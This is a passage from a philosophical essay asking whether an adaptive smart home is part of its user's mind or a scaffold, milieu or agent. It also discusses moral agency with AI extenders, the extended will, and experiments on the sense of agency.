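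A smaller study, *Autistic Adult Online Interoception Feasibility Pilot Program*, had less encouraging results. It followed ten autistic adults through an eight-week online course and compared their scores before and after. Bodily awareness, anxiety and quality of life improved, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. With ten people and no comparison group, the study could show that such a course was practical and that the participants liked it, but it provided little evidence about whether the course worked.

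Another technique uses vibration to discourage spending. Paying with a phone feels less like losing money than handing over cash does, so people tend to spend more. In *Haptic-payment* (2021), Manshad and Brannon tested whether a 3D-printed vibrating controller attached to a phone could restore some of the "pain" of paying. The University of Northern Colorado, where they both worked, says the device reduced overspending online, "even if just by a little". But vibration in shopping apps can also make people expect to be more satisfied with what they buy, so a home that used it to curb spending would need careful design.

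*Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* is the closest of these studies to the sensing part of Utto's home. It reports a pilot trial with 38 autistic people aged 8 to 18. A device called Anxiety Meter estimated their anxiety, and the researchers randomly assigned them either to see the result or to receive no feedback. Participants and researchers knew who was in which group. The trial took place over four laboratory visits, so it couldn't show what would happen if such a device ran in the background at home for a year.

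These interventions depend heavily on people noticing them. Interoceptive training asks people to attend to their bodies, the vibration is supposed to interrupt a purchase, and Anxiety Meter displays a result to its wearer. They are therefore poor evidence that an environment can regulate stress while its user thinks about something else. *Are ambient smart environments sufficient for developing good habits?* similarly argues that lasting good habits need motivation, effort and reflection, and it proposes adding stable, deliberately designed places that openly invite people to practise. If that is right, Utto's home might keep his stress down while he lived there without making him any better at managing it.

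None of these trials tested a whole environment in which one system coordinated light, messages, tasks and spending. *The field of human building interaction for convergent research and innovation*, a 2022 review, found that research still treated buildings mainly as "static containers" rather than active partners. Adding up results from single devices wouldn't show how a whole environment works, because the devices may interfere with one another. For example, a vibration that makes Utto think twice about a purchase also interrupts the calm that the lighting is meant to produce. A useful trial would compare an adaptive home with one that had the same devices on fixed schedules, and would keep measuring people's stress after they moved out.

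## If a smart home is not part of the mind, what is it?

On the embedded view, Utto's home supports his thinking from outside, but so do a quiet street and a good night's sleep, so this answer needs more detail. Writers on technology have described smart surroundings as scaffolds, as a milieu that acts on the people in it, and as agents. Each description highlights a feature that is easy to miss if one starts from Otto's notebook, which he wrote himself, which nobody else uses and which never acts on its own.

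### A scaffold that other people build

Sterelny treats extended minds as a special case of niche construction, in which living things alter their surroundings and then adapt to the changes, as beavers do when they build dams. People do something similar for thinking when they make calendars, maps and notations and teach their children to use them. Colombetti and Krueger explain in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* that Sterelny finds the extended mind thesis too narrow, because it concentrates on one person with one trusted tool, but doesn't reject it.

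Sterelny would instead place every support for thinking on three scales: how far people trust it, how closely it and its user have adapted to each other, and how many people share it. A professional cook trusts her knives, and she and the knives have adapted to each other over years of use. Elizabethan actors, who rehearsed very little and never received the full text of a play, shared a plan of the scenes that hung on the stage, so they could save their memories for the lines. Otto's notebook combines high trust, close adaptation and a single user. Sterelny sees no natural border around such cases, and he says the line between parts of a mind and mere resources for it "must be arbitrary".

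A smart home is unusual on these scales because it adapts to Utto more closely than any knife could, yet it also affects his visitors, and the vendor may run much the same system for thousands of other customers. This affects how vulnerable it is to tampering. Sterelny thought private supports were more vulnerable than shared ones, since a rival could change an address in Otto's notebook but would have to alter a great many maps to misdirect one passenger on the underground. Spurrett replies in *The Extended Cuckoo* that sharing offers little protection where one party controls the whole environment, as in a casino or a single app. A ship at sea may also have only one chart, with nothing to check it against. Utto has a similar problem because every household sees only its own version of the system, so he can't find out from his neighbours that his filter has started treating some senders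 differently.

Spurrett's title refers to the cuckoo, which lives by such tricks. Cuckoo chicks in England call so rapidly that the reed warblers raising them bring extra food. Spurrett imagines a warbler that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick could then get more food by pushing a marker out. It wouldn't have to deceive the warbler's senses or interfere with its brain, because part of the warbler's counting would take place in the nest.

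The example depends on extended cognition, so the risk of tampering is no reason to prefer scaffolding to extension. Spurrett complains that defenders of extended minds usually write as if outside help were always good for the person who gets it. The scaffolding view makes it more natural to ask who put the support there and why. *Hostile Scaffolding*, a paper on gambling machines and casino management systems, addresses this question directly. It defines hostile scaffolding as structure that works through people's ordinary ability to rely on outside support but exploits them for someone else's benefit. Spurrett's paper on technologies that affect feelings begins with the cigarette. The ability to calm Utto with light makes a home useful to him, and it would also make the home useful to someone who wanted to keep him shopping.

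Robert Rupert, who challenged the extended view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), reaches the embedded view by a different argument. In later work he argued that a theory of the mind should follow a distinction psychologists already make in their models, between the fairly stable set of capacities a person brings to every task and the changing outside factors that help with particular tasks. On this account, Utto's mind is roughly what he still has when he stays in a hotel. This test is less decisive for a housebound person who has lived with the same system for ten years.

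### Why a defender of extended minds might not want to build one

Wheeler believes that minds sometimes extend, but he is wary of smart technology that nobody notices. He worries about how neural networks classify things. In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of cars so slightly that people couldn't see any difference, and a network trained to recognise cars classed the altered pictures as something else. Networks have become far more capable since, but even a system that is right most of the time can classify some things in ways no person would.

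Suppose Utto's home uses a network to sort his days into stressful and calm ones and his correspondents into urgent and non-urgent. If he never notices it working, he may not discover its odd judgements until they have done damage. If the network is also part of his mind, Wheeler argues, its judgements become Utto's unconscious beliefs, and other people may blame him for them. If it had learned to rank messages from a certain group of colleagues as unimportant, that would then be his prejudice.

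Wheeler advises making such technology noticeable but not a nuisance, and so aiming for an embedded mind rather than an extended one. Road signs and spoken directions from a map app do this well, since drivers attend to them without losing track of the driving. He contrasts music, which invites people to listen, with the recordings that the Muzak corporation piped into workplaces. Muzak played calm pieces when workers had plenty of energy and livelier ones when they flagged, to keep output even through the day. Utto's home has a good deal in common with Muzak, since it adjusts his light and email to his energy levels.

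The argument assumes that only a phenomenally transparent tool can be part of a mind, which Smart and colleagues deny. If they are right, a filter designed to be noticed might still be part of Utto's mind, and Wheeler's advice wouldn't produce an embedded mind. It would still be good advice, because people can check a judgement only if they know that something has made one.

### A milieu that acts on people

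Utto uses his scaffold, at least in the loose sense that it is there to help him do things. In *Technological Environmentality*, Aydin, González Woge and Verbeek (2018) think that "use" is the wrong word for how people relate to a smart environment. They start from postphenomenology, an approach to philosophy that studies how technologies shape people's relations with the world. Don Ihde, one of its founders, described several such relations. In an embodiment relation, someone perceives the world through a thing, such as a pair of glasses. People can also read a thing, as they do a thermometer, or deal with it directly, as they do a cash machine. In a background relation, the thing runs unattended, like an air conditioner, and affects people's experience without their looking at it or through it.

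A smart home looks like an elaborate air conditioner, but Aydin and colleagues find two reasons to put it in a relation of its own. Glasses stand between a person and the world, whereas the sensors and software of a smart home have merged with the world the person lives in. And the air conditioner only provides a setting, while the smart home detects the people in it, analyses them and acts on them. Ihde's way of writing the background relation and their way of writing the new one, which they call immersion, show the change:

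$$\text{background:}\quad \text{human}\;(\text{technology}/\text{world})$$

$$\text{immersion:}\quad \text{human} \longleftrightarrow \text{technology}/\text{world}$$

The occupants and the house are directed at each other. Philosophers call such directedness intentionality. Here it means that the house picks people out in a particular way and responds to them on that basis, which doesn't imply that the house wants anything.

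Aydin and colleagues give the example of a care home for people with Alzheimer's disease. Chips in the residents' clothes determine which doors open for whom, so that residents can move around freely but can't leave the building and get lost. (Weiser's badges did something similar for office staff.) The system identifies residents only by the clothes they are wearing. The doors affect how residents deal with the building, whom they can meet and what they can do together. Aydin and colleagues therefore call the technology a milieu rather than a means. A means connects a person to something, as a cane connects a blind person to the pavement, whereas a milieu surrounds people and shapes all their connections at once. They call living under this condition "technological environmentality."

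The milieu view describes what sort of life the corridor makes likely for everyone who uses it, including the twenty residents, their visitors and the night staff. Because so many people share the corridor, it would be odd to ask whose mind its doors might belong to, as the extended mind thesis would have us do. The milieu view also covers slow changes in people. Aydin and colleagues expect home assistants to affect what people feel capable of and which tasks they think are worth their time, and these effects would be hard to describe as help with any particular piece of thinking.

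The idea of a milieu is less useful for explaining who is in charge. Aydin and colleagues borrow from the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris the idea that agency belongs neither to the potter nor to the clay but arises between them as they work. They add that people can no more control an ecology of invisible, active technologies than they can control nature. But a smart home differs from clay and nature because it has an owner and runs on software that can be updated. Somebody decided which doors should open for which residents, and somebody could change that tomorrow. The term "milieu" accurately describes the residents' experience, but it can obscure the fact that people made these decisions.

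### An agent, or several

Hildebrandt, in *Smart technologies*, treats smart systems as agents of a limited kind, which keeps attention on the decisions they make. Such an agent acts without its maker's intervention, perceives changes and responds to them, remains a single source of action over time, and adapts to new circumstances. Technologies can have these abilities to different degrees. Hildebrandt grants minimal agency even to an ordinary thermostat, but not to a water tap, which does nothing until someone opens it. Having agency in this sense does not imply that the thermostat thinks or has rights.

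She distinguishes three levels of smartness. A logic-based system follows rules written in advance, such as a rule that holds back every message after 9 p.m. A learning system improves at its task by finding patterns in data, as a filter would if it learned which messages upset Utto. In a multi-agent system, many such components have their own goals and affect one another, and the whole may behave in ways that nobody designed.

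That last possibility best fits a home full of devices from different companies. Suppose the lights dim because Utto's wristband detects stress. He sits still in the dim room, so the calendar classifies him as tired and moves a phone call. The email filter then detects a free hour and releases a batch of messages. Each device has worked properly, but Utto, who was already stressed, now has forty emails. Hildebrandt says that a smart fridge may be an identifiable agent in a home, but that a home made of interacting agents is an environment rather than an agent. Her view is therefore closer to that of Aydin and colleagues than the word "agent" suggests.

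Hildebrandt also argues that systems which anticipate people add "agential affordances" to their surroundings. Most furniture, such as a chair, offers the same opportunities for action whatever could be predicted about the person using it. Utto's home screen, which has dropped the shopping app this afternoon, is different because what he can easily do now depends on what the software predicts he will do. People in such surroundings have to anticipate the systems in turn. Someone who knows that the thermostat learns from every adjustment may put on a sweater for one cold evening instead of changing the setting. The extended mind thesis explains little of this behaviour, since people don't normally have to anticipate how their own memories will respond to them. Hildebrandt concludes that people should learn to interact with smart systems and give up the illusion of simply using them, since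 the systems often use people as a source of data.

Designers face a practical version of the same choice, because they have to give people some idea of what to expect. In *Conceptual Metaphors for Designing Smart Environments*, Kim and Maher (2020) propose that an environment can be designed as a device, a robot or a friend. The three metaphors differ mainly in who starts the interaction. A person starts and directly controls a device, while a robot acts without being told. With a friend, either side may start, and they usually talk. Kim and Maher classed 24 existing designs as 12 devices, five robots and seven friends. The devices included a cube that people turn and tap to control a home, and the robots included a door lock that detects its owner and a bench that changes shape under the people sitting on it. Most of the friends were talking assistants.

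They also asked 146 students in three university courses which metaphor suited each of 18 designs. The students mostly agreed, though many designs that combined several kinds of interaction, such as an assistant with both speech and a touchscreen, fitted more than one metaphor. This is modest evidence, since the students had just learned the metaphors with examples. It suggests that people can apply the scheme easily, but not that they already think about their homes this way.

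In this scheme, an ambient smart environment is by definition a robot, because it acts without a command. Weiser's alarm clock, which asked Sal whether she wanted coffee, was closer to a friend. But the friend metaphor describes only how a system interacts with people. A real friend also acts in one's interests, while an assistant with a warm voice can meet all of Kim and Maher's criteria for friendship and still serve only the interests of the company that made it.

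### One stressful afternoon

At four o'clock on a Tuesday, Utto's pulse is high and he keeps switching between documents. His home infers that he is stressed. It dims the lights in the living room, where a visitor is reading, and holds back a message from his sister asking him to call this evening. The table shows how to interpret this event under each description, and what to look for if the vendor shut the system down overnight.

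| Description | What changes if the system disappears | Whose goals explain the act | Where the visitor comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Utto copes worse, depending on how far he had come to rely on it | Those of its builder, which may or may not match Utto's | Shares the support, or gets in its way |
| Milieu | Habits and relationships change for everyone in the house | Nobody's alone, as they take shape between people and house | Lives in it as Utto does |
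| Another agent | Somebody else has to manage the lights and messages | The system's, as someone set them or as they emerged | Another person the system senses and may misjudge |
| Extended mind | Utto loses part of his mind | Utto's | Feels the effects of someone else's thinking |

Whether the home was scaffolding for Utto's mind or an extension of it, we would expect him to behave the same way after the shutdown. He would probably find it harder to concentrate, and harder still if the home had been helping him for years. As with Otto's notebook, that wouldn't show whether he had lost a support or part of his mind. Colombetti and Krueger report that the philosopher Mark Sprevak finds the two theses very similar in what they explain for cognitive science, and that Clark himself called the debate between them "unproductive". Rupert thinks more is at stake, because accepting extension would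 change how scientists approach their research. It might lead a psychologist to study Utto and his home as one subject, but a psychologist who held the embedded view could run the same study.

The milieu view does make a different prediction, because it takes other people into account. After a year of slow replies, Utto's sister may have given up writing and started telephoning their mother instead. Tests of his concentration won't detect this change, which would remain even after his inbox was restored. To test the prediction, researchers would have to interview the sister and the visitor, whom studies of a single user tend to leave out.

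The lights and the message filter also fail in different ways. Colombetti and Krueger point out that people trust a map to be true, but trust music to have a certain effect on how they feel. The dimmed lights are like the music, so if they fail, Utto stays tense and can probably tell. The filter is more like the map once he has learned to treat a quiet inbox as a sign that nobody needs him. If it fails, he has a false belief about his sister and may feel perfectly calm about it. A shutdown would remove both services, but he would still have the false belief to correct.

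The accounts disagree most clearly about goals, and this disagreement could be tested. Suppose Utto's priorities change because his sister has fallen ill. If her messages soon start coming through, without any change at the company, his own goals explain much of the pattern. Now suppose his priorities stay the same and the vendor starts a subscription drive. If the vendor's offers then reach him on stressful afternoons while his sister's messages still wait, the vendor's goals explain the pattern. Hostile scaffolding and an agent working for someone else both fit the second case easily. The extension theorist would have to say that part of Utto's own attention had begun to serve the vendor's sales goals.

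That is less absurd than it sounds. Spurrett notes that the parts of a mind can pursue aims that conflict with the interests of the whole person, and a craving for cigarettes is no less mental for being bad for the smoker. So a filter with unhelpful aims might still be part of Utto's mind. But a company can't revise a smoker's craving overnight for one customer in ten to see whether sales improve, and it could do precisely that with the filter. (Whether holding back the message counts as something Utto did is a further question.)

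Other disagreements on the list are mostly about terminology. Anyone who calls the home a scaffold can accept that it senses, learns and acts, which is nearly all that Hildebrandt means by agency. Aydin and colleagues attribute agency to an environment, while Hildebrandt says that a collection of agents can become an environment. She focuses on whom the system is smart for and they focus on how living in it changes people, but they would probably agree on the facts about Utto's living room.

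### Does the question decide the boundary?

An extension theorist can accept most of this, because White and colleagues already hold that the boundary of a mind depends on the question being asked. On this view, a home can be a scaffold for one purpose, a milieu for another and part of a mind for a third, without contradiction.

In *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, Clark answers critics who say that the embedded view captures everything of interest at less risk. He argues that, in the relevant cases, this more conservative view threatens to obscure what is going on. Someone who looks only inside Utto's head may treat his planning as a feat of willpower and overlook the arrangement that made it possible. Sterelny makes almost the same charge against the extended mind thesis, that it obscures the variety of ways in which people rely on their surroundings. Both can be right, because the two views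 may hide different things: how closely one person and one tool work together in the case of the embedded view, and the part other people play in the case of the extended view.

The reply makes the original claim less important. If the boundary depends on the question, then "the home is part of Utto's mind" is no longer a discovery about the home that settles other matters, and a critic who draws the line at the skin for another purpose hasn't made a mistake. The reply also doesn't explain why some of these boundaries should count as boundaries of a mind. To find out why the sister's message arrived three hours late, for example, we would have to examine a system that includes Utto, the filter, the vendor's servers and the employee who chose the threshold for "urgent". That boundary is right for the question, but nobody would say that the employee is part of Utto's mind.

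## When the environment acts, is it the user who acts?

Even if the filter that held back the sister's message is part of Utto's mind, it doesn't follow that Utto ignored her, because much of what happens in people's minds is not something they do. Forgetting to write back would have happened in his own brain, but it would not have been an action of his, as deleting her message would have been. Counting the filter as part of his mind might only make the delay more like a lapse of memory than a snub.

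*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of what makes up a thinking process from the question of what makes up an agent. The answers are related, because people need certain mental abilities to act for reasons. But whether a device belongs to the agent also depends on whether the person controls what happens or something is manipulating them, and a theory of cognition doesn't settle that.

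### Extended by a device, or working alongside one

Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), offer a notation for the relation between a person, A, and a device, E. They write A[E] when the device extends the person, A + E when the two work together as separate parties, and A ← E when the device takes over the whole task. They define an extender as something outside the person that couples with them to enable or improve their thinking, with a benefit that disappears when the extender does. A person who loses an extender may be less capable than before they had it if their own skill has declined in the meantime.

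A translation program can fit more than one of these descriptions. Someone who gives it a whole novel and collects the result has outsourced the job. Someone who knows a little of both languages may instead work through the text with the program, notice where it fails and correct what makes no sense. The result can be much better than either could manage alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold count this way of working as extension. They insist that the device must lack autonomy, since if it does the task by itself, the person has a collaborator or a replacement.

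A home that starts actions unasked doesn't necessarily fail this requirement, although Hildebrandt grants some agency even to an ordinary thermostat. The requirement can't be that an extender never starts anything, because a person's own memory often brings up a name they weren't trying to recall, and nobody calls memory a collaborator. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also allow that a parent can extend a child's thinking, although parents are clearly autonomous. A better test is whether E completes the task by itself or provides something that A goes on to use.

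On that reading, different services in Utto's home fit different descriptions. If the home drafts a plan for the day and he reviews and rearranges it, he and the home fit A[E] quite well. When it holds back an email, he contributes nothing between the message's arrival and the decision, so A ← E describes that task better. The lighting is harder to place, since he works by it but doesn't use it to work anything out. White and colleagues' definition of an ambient smart environment rules out deliberate input, so the closer a service comes to their definition, the worse it fits A[E].

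A defender could fairly say that Utto's real task is managing his working day and that sorting email is only one step in it, just as the translator leaves some sentences to the program. But the translator reads the result and can tell where the program went wrong, whereas Utto sees only an inbox with something missing. Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't apply their own requirement very strictly, since their list of future extenders includes systems that plan people's days and reply to their emails.

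For *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, Duus, Cooray and Page (2018) interviewed eight women in the United Kingdom about wearable activity trackers. They concluded that a tracker can extend its wearer's cognition while also exerting agency, which moves back and forth between wearer and device. They therefore reject the idea that a device must be either an extension or an agent, but the disagreement is mostly about the word "agency". Duus and colleagues use it to mean the power to influence a situation, which doesn't require will or intention. A speed bump has that power too, so a tracker can have it without acting for reasons of its own.

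### Six imagined users

Telakivi and colleagues take up A[E] and ask whether a device can change someone's status as a moral agent, meaning a person others can properly hold responsible. They require that a moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation. For each of these three conditions, they imagine one user who meets it only with a device and another who stops meeting it because of a device.

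| Condition | A device creates the capacity | A device undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari has such severe borderline personality disorder that she can't control her impulses. A smart shirt helps her to do so. | Reko's phone assistant schedules his tasks, suggests replies and advises him to drop some tasks, until his choices come from the assistant. |
| Moral deliberation | Riku wants to respond to other people's feelings but can't recognise them. A helmet detects emotion in faces, movements and voices. | Jari's memory enhancer feeds him vivid images of events that never happened, and he bases his moral reasoning on them. |
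| Motivation | Lisa is depressed and can't begin what she has decided to do. A pump monitors her mood and releases chemicals that raise her motivation. | Sari leaves difficult moral decisions to a "moral enhancer". Its prompts come to feel foreign to her, and she loses the motivation to follow them. |

The devices are hypothetical, though Telakivi and colleagues say much of the technology for them exists. They also stress that the capacities come in degrees. Riku was already a moral agent in most areas of his life, and the helmet extends this to social situations in which others can now expect him to notice that he has upset someone.

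Lisa's case is the least convincing example of extension. Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't count drugs that improve thinking as extenders, because these act on the brain and leave all the thinking inside it. The part of Lisa's pump that tracks her moods could count as an extender, but the chemicals seem more like medication. Telakivi and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably be harder for a device to supply motivation than to help someone recognise emotions.

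Reko's case is the closest to Utto's. His assistant also plans his day in ways he wouldn't have thought of, and at first it works well. The story then moves quickly from Reko's feeling that he is no longer in charge to the conclusion that he isn't. Unlike Utto, who often gets no prompt, Reko receives prompts that he could in principle ignore, so a reader may want to know what happened when he tried.

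### Part of the agent only when it helps?

It seems natural to say that Mari and her shirt together form a moral agent, and that Mari alone would not be one in this respect. Most people would say that Reko is a moral agent and his assistant gets in his way, not that the two together form something that isn't a moral agent. Telakivi and colleagues point out that we judge the two cases differently, although both consist of a person and a device that does part of the person's thinking.

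Telakivi and colleagues reverse the order of the argument and start from the capacities, because studying the mechanism often doesn't settle whether a device is part of the agent or an outside cause. An entity with the three capacities is a moral agent, so whatever gives it those capacities is part of it. Mari's shirt is part of the agent because it helps to create her capacity for free choice. Reko already had that capacity and the assistant suppresses it, so the assistant is not part of the agent.

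Mari's doctor could find out whether she now controls her impulses and responds to reasons without first deciding whether the shirt is part of her. The boundary of the agent would then follow from what the doctor found. The argument is therefore not circular, although it can look as if the shirt is part of Mari because it makes her agency possible, and her agency includes the shirt because the shirt is part of her. It becomes circular only if someone uses the boundary to show that Mari is responsible for her temper, because the boundary already depends on her being fit to bear responsibility.

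The same asymmetry occurs without technology. Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety attacks sometimes lead him to bully his teammates. His coach praises him when he stays calm and attributes the bad behaviour to his condition. Ilari's effort to stay calm and his ADHD are equally inside his head, but the coach treats only the effort as Ilari's own. So drawing the line this way around a device doesn't make technology a special case, but it also shows that the line reflects an evaluation as well as a fact about how the system works.

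The rule has awkward consequences. Reko's assistant might have been part of him while it helped him and stopped being part of him as he came to depend on it, even if the software never changed. Telakivi and colleagues also accept that one device may strengthen agency in one respect and weaken it in another. Utto's home might help him resist impulsive spending while making his plans for him, in which case it would be both part of him and outside him. That is manageable if the two functions are separate, but White and colleagues imagine a single model guiding both.

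The rule concerns capacities rather than results, so Utto can't use it to disown every mistake. If the filter generally helps him decide what deserves his attention, it is still part of him on the day it delays his sister's message. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who argue that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation stay the same whether a device is part of the user or an outside cause.

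### Arranging the world to keep a resolution

People have always influenced their own later actions by arranging their surroundings. Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that what looks like willpower is often the result of organising one's life so as not to need much of it. They call this distributed willpower, and it is central to their idea of an extended will, which depends on a person's surroundings as well as on what goes on in their head. To show how procrastination unfolds, though not why people do it, they use a model in which people discount the future very steeply when it is near and much less steeply when it is far away. A common formula for such discounting is

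$$V = \frac{x}{1 + kD}$$

where x is how good or bad an event will be, D is the delay before it, k measures impatience and V is how much the event matters to the person now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that filling in a tax form would cause Utto 10 units of unpleasantness on 1 May and 15 on 8 May. Let k be 1 per day. On 1 April, the earlier date feels like 10/31, or about 0.32 units, and the later one like 15/38, or about 0.39, so he resolves to do the form on 1 May. When that day comes, doing it at once feels like the full 10 units, while doing it in a week feels like 15/8, or about 1.9. He puts it off and regrets it a week later.

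In April, Utto can arrange things so that he is more likely to keep his resolution in May. Heath and Anderson describe three kinds of arrangement. Triggers set off a routine, as running shoes left in front of the coffee maker do. Chutes make the right action easy. One of their examples is Gerrit Rietveld's Schröder House of 1924, which has a folding desk and chair by the entrance, with pens, envelopes and stamps, so that Mrs Schröder could answer a letter as soon as she opened it. Ladders make the wrong action harder, as software that blocks the web at certain hours does. People also let others control them, as Ulysses did when he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast.

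If Utto sets his home to lock shopping apps after ten, he is using the lock to control himself, and not shopping at eleven is plausibly his own achievement, even though a machine does the locking. Ulysses similarly had his sailors tie the knots, but he specified the temptation and what they should do about it. A home that learns which temptations to block, and when, makes those decisions for the user as well.

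Anderson (2013), in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, distinguishes a "legislative" side of autonomy from an "executive" side, which consists in carrying out the intentions one has autonomously chosen. A learning system can support the executive side by finding better ways to help Utto keep his bedtime resolution. But if it infers from his glucose readings that he should go to bed an hour earlier, and dims the lights to match, it has started making resolutions for him. The learned arrangement then extends his will only if it serves a resolution he can recognise as his own.

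The system can also learn from the wrong behaviour. On 1 May, Utto dismisses the reminder about his tax form. If the home learns from corrections, as Mozer's did, it may stop sending tax reminders, and so adopt the preference that he made the arrangement to resist. A home that follows only the instructions he gave in April avoids this problem, but it can't adapt if he falls ill.

Heath and Anderson don't think people must choose every support themselves. Television stations used to stop broadcasting around midnight, bars closed and buses stopped running, which helped people go to bed. They see the danger of paternalism in this argument, but also worry about those who suffer most when such supports disappear. Still, everyone in town knew when the last bus left, whereas if Utto's home has slowed his apps to get him to bed, he may just think the internet connection is bad.

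### Experiments on the feeling of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists can ask people to rate it, or measure it indirectly through intentional binding. This is the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect, such as a button press and the sound it causes, as closer together in time than they are. Researchers therefore take a shorter estimate of the interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

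Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a simple flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them experts at controlling aircraft, watched their plane follow a route and changed its heading when another aircraft appeared in the way. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and people only pressed the button. At the fourth, they just watched.

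After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, the screen showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. They completed nine trials at each level of automation and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, their estimates grew longer and their ratings fell. The effects were large, with a partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Within individuals, longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, although each person's correlation rested on only four levels. At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates.

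Three of the four levels ended with the same button press, so the differences between them suggest that making a decision matters to the sense of agency, and that confirming a machine's decision doesn't fully replace making one. If a home asks Utto to tap "OK" on a finished plan, he may feel less like the plan's author than the home's designers hope.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied what happens when people give an instruction and a computer acts on it. In their first online experiment, which analysed data from 35 people, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction and a square moved that way. Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the beep but overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement.

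The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep and added a score. A ghost moved left or right and gained or lost 10 points. In one condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their chosen direction aloud before the ghost moved. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The interval between key press and voice showed binding, with an average adjusted error of about −42 milliseconds. The interval between voice and movement did not, with an error of about +31 milliseconds that was not significantly different from zero. Whether people had chosen the direction made no difference to either interval.

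People's ratings of how far they had caused the ghost to move depended heavily on their choice. They mostly claimed the movement after choosing a direction that won points and mostly disowned it after pressing the space bar. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should get them to reflect on what they have done, because the immediate feeling won't lead them to take it.

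The ratings are more persuasive than the time estimates. The second interval began with the computer's voice rather than an action by the participant, so a lack of binding there is weak evidence about whether people felt they had moved the ghost. Didion and colleagues also adjusted the errors for the length of the interval. The adjusted errors average about zero overall, so a negative figure for one interval tends to produce a positive figure for the other. The safest conclusion is that the first interval felt shorter relative to the second, though they say the unadjusted errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern.

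The computer followed a fixed program, so neither experiment shows how people experience an AI system that has learned their habits. The closest evidence on assistance is an earlier study that Didion and colleagues describe, in which a little help from a computer preserved people's sense of agency but a lot of help reduced it, even when it got them to their goal. The space bar is still a useful comparison for smart homes because telling a home to "keep my stress down" is a similarly general instruction, although a good home wouldn't choose its actions at random. If the result carries over, Utto will readily claim the effects of "hold all email until noon" but not those of the general instruction.

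### Feeling in control and being in control

A magician can steer someone towards a particular card while leaving them convinced that they chose it freely. The theoretical paper *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) uses this technique, called forcing, to distinguish between agency over a decision, over a bodily action and over an outcome. The magician interferes while the spectator is choosing, but the spectator then picks up the card themselves, so a measure that links actions to outcomes may detect nothing unusual.

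Utto's home acts at the same stage when it hides a shopping app, and whatever he does instead will feel like his own idea. Toida points out that surroundings can change how likely people are to choose something without removing any option. Such influence can't cancel agency by itself, because it is everywhere and almost nobody would ever choose anything if it did. But it does make Utto's feeling of having decided poor evidence about what led to his decision.

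Success can also mislead people about how much control they have. Toida reviews experiments in which people felt much less agency when they failed to reach a goal, and others in which feedback about success or failure changed the feeling afterwards, though the actions were nearly identical. A home that helps Utto finish his work might therefore make him feel more in control while it makes more of his decisions. Conversely, if he has forgotten asking for email to wait until noon, the silence may feel imposed on him even though the home is following his instruction. Reko's feeling that he was no longer in charge was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't prove that he had lost control.

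The measures have their own problems. Toida reports that binding can occur when a machine causes an event, and that it doesn't always differ between voluntary and passive movements. In one study, giving people a choice of action changed their ratings but not their binding; in another, more options increased binding. Bergström and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear whether objective and subjective measures measure control in the same sense. The close agreement that Berberian and colleagues found may therefore be limited to tasks in which people can easily see how much the machine is doing.

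A better test of whether Utto is in control would be to change what he wants and see whether the home's behaviour changes with it. He could ask for his sister's messages to come through immediately, then check a week later whether they do. No measure of how he feels can replace this test, and he can run it only if he knows the filter exists.

### Does the pupil own the answer?

Ilari's story raises the question of credit. He gets a smartwatch that detects the bodily signs of an attack, buzzes and reminds him to take calming steps. Similar wristbands exist for children with ADHD. His behaviour improves a great deal, with less effort. One could give him less credit because staying calm has become easier, or the same credit because his intentions haven't changed. Telakivi and colleagues emphasise that the watch frees him from a burden that made an ordinary duty heroic. He may deserve less admiration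 for staying calm, but it is still his own doing, since the watch only prompts him and he takes the steps.

Nadia is a hypothetical pupil in a classroom that adjusts to her. When her attention drifts, the room brightens the light over her desk. When she makes mistakes, it slows the exercise, and if she stays stuck, it highlights the part of the problem she has overlooked. She then answers a question about fractions correctly.

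Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that whatever A[E] creates should belong to A, whereas ownership is shared in A + E. If the classroom extended Nadia, the whole answer would therefore be hers. But the room controls on its own when to slow down and what to highlight, so by their own requirement it looks more like a collaborator. The answer could still be hers, because good teachers do the same things autonomously and nobody says that they share authorship of every sum their pupils get right.

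What the help contributed matters more. Better light and a slower pace give Nadia the chance to work out the answer without telling her anything about it, whereas cues give her some information. On a question with four options, a guess is right 25% of the time. That rises to 50% if the room rules out two wrong options, and to 100% if it rules out three. Her answer could still come from real understanding, but the more options the room rules out, the weaker the evidence for that understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* raises the possibility that AI lets people behave as if they had enhanced natural intelligence, and a series of correct answers given with heavy cues could be an example.

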